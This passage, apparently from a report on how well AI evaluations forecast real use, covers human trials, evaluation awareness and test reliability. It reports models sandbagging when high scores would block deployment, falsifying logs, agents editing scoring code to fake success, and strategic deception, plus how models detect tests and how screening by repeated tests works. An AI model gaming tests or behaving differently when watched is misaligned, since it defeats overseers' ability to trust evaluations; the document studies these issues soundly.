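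The other method replaced each participant with a second language model, which received the scenario and asked the chatbot for help. In 300 conversations, these simulated participants chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human figures. Their results were also too uniform, because in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right action or none did.

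If a simulation only overestimates success, a team can easily correct it by calibrating it on a small human sample, as Persson and colleagues did with headlines. But calibration only helps if simulated results rise and fall with real ones. When the artificial patients did 10 points better on the course of action in one scenario than in another, GPT-4o's human users did only 3.3 points better on average. For the other two models, the figures were 3.1 and 2.0 points, with margins of error that reach zero. For naming conditions, human results barely changed as simulated results rose, falling slightly for all three models, so a calibrated forecast would have been almost the same for every scenario.

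These comparisons are across scenarios, so they show that a developer could not have used either method to predict which health problems users handle badly. They don't settle trial-level surrogacy, which here means whether a model with a higher MedQA score would serve its users better. Answering that would require comparing many models, and Bean and colleagues tested only three.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

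Researchers who study biological risk worry about *uplift*, which is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a wet lab, where people handle living cells and chemicals. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production) formed the core of a procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

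The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues note that leading models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. They chose the models for the trial for their strong scores on three such tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 participants with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%).

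Test scores and completion rates have no common scale, so we cannot calculate how wrong the tests were, though we can do this for human forecasts of completion rates. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 27.0% of the model group and 12.0% of the internet group to finish. These forecasts were off by factors of 5.2 and 1.8, respectively.

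Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the models' test scores and participants' results in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also not have made full use of the models. For example, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. The models also made mistakes: they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

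### What nine successes can rule out

The completion rates were similar, but only nine people finished the core sequence, too few to show whether the models helped. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The forecasters' ratio, 27.0/12.0 = 2.25, lies inside that interval, so the trial did not refute their forecast of how much the models would help, although it did refute their forecast of how many people would finish.

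Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the internet group's rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate to about 12%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need a little over 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

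Measurements with more successes suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they fitted a statistical model to pooled data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%, and an effect above 2.6 was unlikely. However, the researchers turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, and the results depend on assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

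Researchers disagree about whether uplift trials should aim for a statistical verdict. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), whose team tried out a protocol on volunteers, argues that trials should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, since regulators do not currently need a single yes or no. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations from an international group, recommends calculating the necessary sample size in advance and accepting a new claim about the effects of AI only at p < 0.005. Hong and colleagues' best result for cell culture, p = 0.025 among participants who attended nearly every session, does not meet that threshold.

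The stricter threshold guards against false claims of an effect, but a safety decision also needs protection against missing a real one. A developer who wants to rely on the absence of uplift needs the upper end of the interval to be low, and a p-value doesn't show where that upper end is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, comes closer to meeting this need by recommending that reports make clear what an uplift experiment does and does not have the power to show. Step-by-step records like those in this trial are useful to both camps because they describe how people got stuck and provide enough events to analyse.

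### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers accept

Software allows a more direct comparison, because experts can judge the same work that an automatic test has scored. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix, and an automated grader runs tests on it. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. A pass also does not mean that the project would accept the fix.

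METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. METR counted a fix as acceptable only if it passed the grader and the maintainer would have merged it into the project.

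Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. On average, the grader's scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7 for the adjusted gap. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the fixes that passed the grader would not have been merged. The adjusted rates could be slightly too low, because a maintainer may have recognised some of the human fixes.

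METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

| Model, in order of release | Time horizon by the automated grader | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
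| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The grader's figure rises with every model, but the maintainers' figure falls at two of the four steps. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many fixes that would once have failed the grader passed it, but maintainers rejected them for poor code quality. This resembles the retailer's update that raised the score without helping customers. The evidence is weak, though, because the five models come from two companies and are not a series of updates to one product. METR also warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. It draws a firm conclusion only about the size of the gap, and says the evidence only suggests that maintainers' acceptance is improving more slowly than the scores.

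The gap also doesn't measure a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, whereas human programmers usually can. A company whose reviewers give the model feedback might therefore see a smaller gap, though this would take up the reviewers' time. METR also thinks better prompting could remove many of the complaints about style and project standards.

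### The same answer, rated for different users

In these comparisons, a reply or a fix was either right or wrong. But personal advice can be safe for one person and harmful to another, so its score depends on whom the scorer has in mind. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. A fourth model, o3, then rated the safety of each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

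One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommended eating slightly less and weighing oneself once or twice a week, which is reasonable for most adults. One of the profiles described a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, for whom these habits could trigger a relapse. The reply mentioned eating disorders only in a general warning near the end.

GPT-5's financial advice scored 5.04 when rated for a generic user. The same replies scored 5.76 for clients with low vulnerability, 4.90 for those with medium vulnerability and 3.22 for those with high vulnerability. The drop of about two points for the most vulnerable group was similar for the other models and for health questions. If 70% of real users had low vulnerability, 20% medium and 10% high, GPT-5's average score for financial advice would be 5.33, slightly better than the generic score. With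 equal shares, it would be 4.63. A developer who saw only one of these averages could not tell which group was at risk, so each group's score needs to be reported separately.

Real users often share facts about themselves, which might let the model adapt its advice. To test this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about a point remained between the generic and the personal ratings. For GPT-5's financial advice the gap shrank from 1.86 to 0.75, and for Claude's health advice from 2.22 to 1.44. Using the facts that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that users said they would be most likely to share, made no significant difference, largely because the two lists overlapped.

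This experiment is further from deployment than the other three, since no real person received advice and a language model, o3, did all the rating. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings. A model that has just read a list of someone's hardships may mark advice down more than a doctor or financial adviser would. The effect's direction is plausible and consistent across models, but a developer should not treat the two-point drop as a measure of harm.

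### Carrying the results to new models, users and tasks

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, people and task. It recommends reporting each result with the population, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect and its interval, what the AI was compared with, and the study period. In this format, the wet-lab result is that among novices in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone. Any broader claim needs further evidence. The software and advice studies don't fit this format because neither randomly assigned people to use AI. The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies.

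The most obvious difficulty is that developers have released much stronger models since both trials. The guidelines advise keeping the model version fixed during a trial, but this was hard even over the eight weeks of the wet-lab trial, because participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. An old effect size is a poor forecast for a new model, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that current systems could do. The reasons behind an effect may hold for longer, which is why the guidelines also ask researchers to collect chat logs and interviews. A newer chatbot that asks patients about missing symptoms could reduce the first loss in the medical trial without affecting the second. More accurate DNA sequences would remove one obstacle in the laboratory but would not teach anyone to judge the health of cells by eye.

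Results for one group of users or one set of tasks may not hold for another. Bean and colleagues recruited people to match UK demographics, so their findings apply more readily to the British public than the wet-lab findings do to would-be attackers, who could study at home and ask friends for help. The wet-lab rules prohibited participants from doing either. METR's adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, so a developer who had measured it on scikit-learn alone and subtracted it from the pytest score would have been wrong by about 25 points.

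Trials are also only stand-ins for deployment. The participants in the medical trial were not ill or frightened, the laboratory was fully equipped, and the maintainers knew that no fix would be added to their project. None of these studies compares its results with outcomes after release, so none can show that a model that does better in a trial will do better in use. Records of real use could supply part of that comparison for chatbots that give health advice.

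The retailer can still use a trial to estimate how often customers would act on a misleading reply, which no automatic test can measure. It could give volunteers an invented problem with an order, show some of them a misleading reply, and record how many would act on it. If 40% did, the test's rate of 1,200 misleading replies per 100,000 would mean about 480 customers acting on false information. That rate has to come from the large test because misleading replies are too rare for a small trial to measure. The 40% would be the weakest part of the estimate, because volunteers with no money at stake may check a reply less carefully than customers waiting for a refund.

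## Experiments on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

Like the volunteers in the retailer's trial, a language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because it may reply differently to prompts that look like tests. Researchers discuss this as "evaluation awareness", but they use the term for several things, most of which do not by themselves make a test misleading.

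### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may be able to distinguish a test from real use when asked. Its written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer, may include a statement that it seems to be in a test. The model may also act differently because it recognises the test, and only this difference in action biases a forecast directly.

Models' ability to tell tests from real use is well documented. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues, who found that leading models could classify transcripts as one or the other better than chance, although the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. A model that can make this distinction when asked may never make it unprompted.

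What a model writes is an unreliable sign of whether it recognises a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned testing, even in scenarios designed to tempt them to misbehave. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed models' internal activity towards a pattern typical of tests. The models then mentioned testing more often, but the increase varied between models. Internal activity can therefore influence what a model writes about testing without fully determining it.

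A model's statement that it is being tested does not show that this belief affected its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) had language models control a simulated robot. In one hazardous task, a model described the environment in its reasoning as "a simulated eval" and noted that refusing might be correct. It then noted that the operator's instruction was explicit and that the test probably required pouring the liquid, and it poured the liquid. The transcript cannot show what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

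### How recognition biases a failure rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the cases it takes as real and 1% of those it takes as tests. If it takes 90% of test items as tests, the test reports a misbehaviour rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%.

If the model takes every real case as real, the rate in use will be 4%, about three times the forecast.

More generally, let t be the share of test items that the model takes as tests and d the share of real cases that it takes as tests. Let m_real and m_test be its misbehaviour rates in cases it takes as real and as tests. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

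rate in use − rate in test = (t − d) × (m_real − m_test).

The first bracket measures how well the model tells tests from real use, and the second measures how much it acts on the difference. If either is zero, there is no bias. Test results are therefore accurate forecasts for a model that recognises every test but behaves the same regardless, or one that suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use. If the model behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested, the second bracket is negative and the test results overstate the danger.

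Discarding every reply in which the model mentions a test may barely reduce the bias, because the model can take an item as a test without saying so. Suppose it takes 900 of 1,000 items as tests and says so in half of them. The developer discards those 450 replies and keeps 550, of which 450 are from items the model took as tests and 100 from items it took as real. The expected number of failures is 4.5 in the first group and 4 in the second, or about 1.5% of the replies kept.

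To estimate the second bracket, researchers have to change what a model takes a case to be while keeping the case itself the same.

### Telling a model that it is or is not in a test

The simplest method is to add a line to the model's instructions about whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this with a model trained to produce a certain marker in situations resembling a test. Saying that the situation was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and saying that it was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset. Saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. The experiment shows that such cues can change a model's behaviour, but not how strongly ordinary models respond to them.

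Telling an ordinary model that it is being tested or deployed may not change which one it takes the situation to be. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were in deployment still had a 15% to 55% probability of answering that they were in an evaluation. The style of the prompts could outweigh the explicit statement. If such a statement makes no difference to behaviour, the model may behave the same way even when it recognises a test, or the statement may not have changed whether it thought it was in one.

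A weak label also makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose a deployment label reduces the share of items that the model in the example takes as tests from 90% to 55%. Its misbehaviour rate rises from 1.3% to 2.35%, an increase of 1.05 percentage points, although the model misbehaves 3 points more often on items it doesn't take as tests than on items it does. Dividing 1.05 by the 0.35 change in the share recovers the 3 points, provided the label affects behaviour in no other way. Researchers can make this correction only if they also measure how much the label changed that share.

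In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study that included o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya revisited the study for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They say that o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend, and that these statements causally influenced how often it misbehaved. They don't give the size or direction of the effect.

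During an early part of o3's training, which aimed at capability and came before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model stated that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one of these tests, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. As training went on, the model reasoned more about who might be checking, but its rate of misaligned actions in this test showed no significant net change.

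Another experiment kept the questions the same but changed the consequences of the model's score. Both versions told the model that it was being evaluated. In one, scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, scoring below the threshold would. Over training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. How often a model mentions testing therefore depends on the scenario's incentives as well as on how artificial it looks.

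Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the model at the end of this training with the released model. They measured *metagaming*, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario's story.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

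Both measures fell in the first test and rose in the second. This does not show that metagaming causes misbehaviour, because the alignment training the model went through in between could have changed both. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model in the first test had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing its metagaming down.

### Suppressing the internal signs of a test

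Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and change the model's internal processing. As a model processes text, it produces large arrays of numbers called *activations*. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that is stronger for test-like text than for other text, then subtract it while the model runs, a technique called *steering*. If the model misbehaves more often without the pattern, recognising the test may have been improving its behaviour.

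Anthropic has run such experiments on its own models before release, including one covered in its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card, suppressing representations linked to testing and monitoring made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. The suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. If these results hold in real use, ordinary tests of this model would underestimate its cooperation with misuse but would be less biased for the last three behaviours.

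Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the researchers chose internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. Suppressing that feature greatly reduced how often the model mentioned testing and increased its misaligned behaviour. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua writes more cautiously that suppression sometimes increased misaligned responses.

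These results are hard to interpret partly because a pattern in a model's activity that is associated with tests may also affect behaviour directly. Test prompts often contain harmful requests, so the same pattern might help the model both to recognise a test and to refuse. Suppressing it would then reduce refusals even if recognising tests had no influence on them.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mentions of being tested from refusals in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They identified the neurons (single numbers among the activations) that differed most between sentences mentioning a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed each of these neurons at its average value in the rest of the reasoning. Across the models and question sets in their main experiments,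 between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses originally mentioned a test. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced this share to at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell.

To find out why, they first looked at questions on which QwQ-32B never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 of the selected neurons reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing 30,000 random neurons reduced them only to 54.5%. Removing statements about testing could not explain the drop, because the model made none on these questions. The researchers then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the output that contributes directly to refusal. Comparing the results gave these estimates.

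| Possible cause of the fall in refusals | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Missing statements about testing | 4–10%, with margins of error that include zero |
| Direct effect on refusal | 48–57% |
| Weaker unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

If suppression reduced refusals by 10 points, about 5 points would come from the direct effect, and awareness, whether or not the model stated it, could account for at most the other 5. Attributing the whole drop to awareness would overestimate its effect by a factor of two or more. When Feng and colleagues fixed only 1,000 neurons, statements about testing became much rarer but refusals hardly changed.

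The shares apply to one model and one set of questions, but the same problem could affect any steering experiment. A common safeguard is to repeat the intervention with a random pattern. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) did this with a small Llama model and found that steering changed its results on three tasks, while random patterns did not reproduce any of these changes. This rules out general disruption as the cause, but a steering pattern that overlaps with refusal would also pass the check. Anthropic's results therefore show that suppression can change behaviour, but without a further test like that of Feng and colleagues, they don't show how much of the change comes from awareness.

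### When recognition makes a model do worse

Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), although they mentioned testing much more often there. A forecast based on the test would have overestimated how often they ignored warnings in real use.

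The models' beliefs about what the test measured may explain the gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they inferred that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in their material. The overall success rate was 46.1%. A model that mistakes a warning for a malicious instruction has a reason to ignore it. But these figures compare different attempts, and a clearly written warning might be both easier to interpret and easier to respect. Infobae also reports that the match between test cases and real cases was only approximate.

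OpenAI adds that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. With only six models, this is modest evidence that the test could still help to rank them, even though it gave the wrong rate for each.

A model might also misbehave in a test because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) therefore recommends reporting what kind of test a model thinks it is in, rather than only how often it mentions testing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes as safety tests, 7% of those it takes as capability tests, and 4% of those it takes as real. A test with equal numbers of the first two kinds would give an average of 4%, matching the rate in cases it takes as real only by coincidence. A different mix would give the wrong rate.

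### Why realistic and artificial scenarios are hard to compare

Researchers can also look for the effect of awareness by comparing an artificial scenario with a realistic one, but the two usually differ in other ways too. Suppose the retailer's artificial test has one tidy question about order number 12345, while the realistic version copies an old support ticket with spelling mistakes, two earlier replies and a missing date. If the assistant misleads the customer in 1% of the artificial cases and 3% of the realistic ones, it may have recognised the artificial test, or the realistic ticket may have been harder to understand. A fairer comparison would use the same ticket twice and change only a detail that suggests a test, such as the name of the database.

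Comparing replies that mention a test with replies that don't has a similar weakness. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. All three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. Suspicion may have made them more careful, or the most obvious hazards may have been the easiest both to recognise as tests and to refuse. *SayDo* warns that simulated tests could underestimate unsafe behaviour if the pattern holds more generally, but also says that awareness does not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

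*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment around it. An odd request that makes a model suspect it is being tested should also do so in real use. This kind of suspicion causes no bias as long as the mix of tasks is the same in both settings, because t and d in the earlier formula rise together. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment raises only t. To tell the two kinds apart, the institute collected records of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for real tasks in a real environment.

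Making the scenario more realistic may not stop models from recognising a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario was. But replacing an implausible request with a plausible one changes what the test measures, so a change in behaviour could come from the new request rather than from reduced awareness. Replaying real conversations keeps the tasks the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models show signs of awareness in such simulations at rates close to those in real use.

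### When a system cannot tell the test from the task

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what a developer could learn if a system had no way to tell whether it was in a test. Their answer is a theorem about idealised agents, not an experiment. A developer must decide whether to deploy a system that may be aligned, meaning that it wants what the developer wants, or misaligned. In each episode the system chooses a good or a bad action, but only the choice in deployment has real effects:

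| What happens | Developer and aligned system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed, good action | G | −1 |
| Deployed, bad action | −1 | R |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 |

If the system knows when it is in a test, both types choose the good action there, and the test reveals nothing. But the developer can run identical copies of the system, each without any memory of earlier episodes. If the tests also look exactly like the real task, a misaligned system has to choose the good action with the same probability p every time. Suppose the developer runs N tests and deploys the system only if every action was good. The misaligned system's expected payoff is then

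p^N × [(1 − p)R − p],

which is highest at p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). Always acting well would get it deployed, but only to do something it doesn't want to do. Always acting badly would mean that it is never deployed. Its best choice lies in between, so each test has some chance of exposing it.

In this example, R = 9 and G = 0.1, so a bad action harms the developer ten times as much as a good one benefits it. The developer initially assigns a 50% probability to the system being misaligned.

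| Number of tests | Chance of a good action in each test | Chance that a misaligned system passes every test | Probability of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 31% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 12% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

As the number of tests grows, the misaligned system behaves better in each one but becomes less likely to pass them all. Chen and colleagues call this *screening*. It avoids the problem of a single decision that governs every reply, because a system that can't tell whether the tests have ended cannot decide to behave well only until they do.

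Repeated tests can also *discipline* a misaligned system, making it behave well often enough to be worth deploying. This is possible when R is greater than 1/G, for example when R = 9 and G = 1. With these values, the developer benefits on average from deploying any system that acts well more than half the time, and a misaligned system still benefits from being deployed if it acts well up to 90% of the time. With many tests, the developer can set a pass mark slightly below 90% and promise to deploy any system that meets it. A misaligned system will then act well about 90% of the time, in deployment as well as in the tests.

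Discipline works only if the developer commits to a deployment rule in advance. Otherwise, a developer who expects to gain even from a misaligned system would deploy it whatever the test results, so the system would have no incentive to behave well. Screening works without commitment if the system has no memory of earlier episodes. If it remembers them, the developer can keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random. Without commitment, however, these tests are worthless, because a misaligned system can identify the last possible episode as real and always misbehaves there.

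These results can still hold in a weaker form when the system partly recognises tests. Chen and colleagues let the system receive clues about whether an episode is real. They prove that a developer who commits to the rule can still screen almost perfectly with enough tests, provided that every clue also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. The guarantee, which covers screening but not discipline, no longer holds if a clue appears only in deployment.

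Rare clues can greatly increase the number of tests required. With R = 9, there must be at least one clue after which a misaligned system acts badly at least 10% of the time, because otherwise it would lose more from deployment than it gained. If no clues exist, 29 tests are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. If the relevant clue appears independently in only 1% of tests, each test may have as little as a 0.1% chance of exposing the system, in which case the developer needs about 3,000 tests for the same 95% chance, by the rule of three.

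The theorem also assumes that the system pursues a fixed goal, knows the rules, plans consistently and cares only about what happens in deployment. It assumes that the developer can recreate the real choice in a test and recognise a bad action, and that testing uses no resources, so the developer can always run more tests.

The assumption that an aligned system never chooses the bad action fits current evidence least well. OpenAI's models sometimes ignored warnings, possibly because they had misread the purpose of the test. If an aligned system made such a mistake in 0.1% of tests, it would have only a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. That is no better than the misaligned system's chance in the example, so passing every test would not help the developer tell the two apart.

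## How the tests themselves have been checked

Real tests often miss bad actions and sometimes mark good work as a failure, although Chen and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a bad action when a test provokes one. Researchers have looked for such errors by reviewing published tests. They can also plant a known fault in a model and see whether an assessment finds it, which helps them estimate how many other faults the assessment would miss.

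### What agents did on the way to their scores

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out a task over many steps. Most tests of agents record only whether the final result was right. Logs are step-by-step records of what an agent read, wrote and did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) closely read hundreds of logs from prominent benchmarks, sorted the problems they found into types, and compared these with problems that METR, Apollo Research and other testing organisations had reported.

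Some agents scored well without the ability the test was meant to measure. Agents in hacking exercises found the answers on blogs, coding agents looked up later versions of a project, and some changed the scoring code to report success. Others scored lower than they should have. Errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some tests. A scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Overly strict marking led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research.

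A pass-or-fail score can also hide how much damage an agent did. In some runs, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. If the retailer's assistant fails one test case by handing it to a human and another by paying a refund twice, the score counts each as one failure.

Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve simulated airline customers, as a detailed example. One of its measures counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, so an agent with an independent 80% chance of success per attempt would solve only 0.8⁵ = 33% of tasks. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks caused this measure to understate the leading agents' performance by nearly 50%. The logs also contained kinds of failure that would probably be catastrophic in real use but were not visible in the scores. The test therefore understated both the agents'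 ability and the harm they could cause, and no single correction to the score could fix both errors.

This review shows which errors occur, but not how common they are across benchmarks. Log reviews can also miss problems. Kirgis and colleagues advise deciding first what the analysis is for. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, can check every suspected case by hand, so the main concern is overlooking a real one.

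### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on construct validity, external validity and *content validity* (whether a test covers the full scope of the property), and settled disagreements by majority vote.

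Uuk and colleagues classed a study as speculative if it was rated "insufficient" on any of the three. They treated studies with mostly "caution" ratings as weak evidence for or against the property, and those with mostly "reasonable" ratings as strong evidence. They then combined the studies of each property.

| Property | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but artificial prompts may explain the behaviour |
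| Reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The soundest study found against it, and two others did not rule out memorised answers |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative | Two studies disagree |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, pursuing the wrong goal in new settings | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |

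"Weakly plausible" describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The verdicts are weak mainly because the tests had flaws, not because they found nothing. No study achieved high external validity. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by a large group of experts, warns more generally of a gap between test results before release and performance in the real world.

The verdict on situational awareness doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use, because it covers only systems available up to mid-2025 and depends heavily on the scoring. Stricter scoring would change it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

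Uuk and colleagues say that poor external validity may lead researchers to underestimate the real risk. It could also lead them to overestimate it, as when OpenAI's models ignored warnings more often in a test than in real use. Uuk and colleagues add that a highly realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a model on the open internet to find out whether it can spread. A regulator who insists on strong evidence for such a property may therefore never get it, whether or not the danger is real.

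### Why an answer to a questionnaire may not predict an action

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. One casts the model as a babysitter and offers two options, to keep the child safe or to expose the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor basis for claims about agents that use the same model. The claims depend on two assumptions:

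- **Scaffold-generalisation.** The model's answers match what it does inside a *scaffold*, the software that connects it to tools and memory.
- **Situation-generalisation.** Its behaviour carries over to the range of real situations that it will meet.

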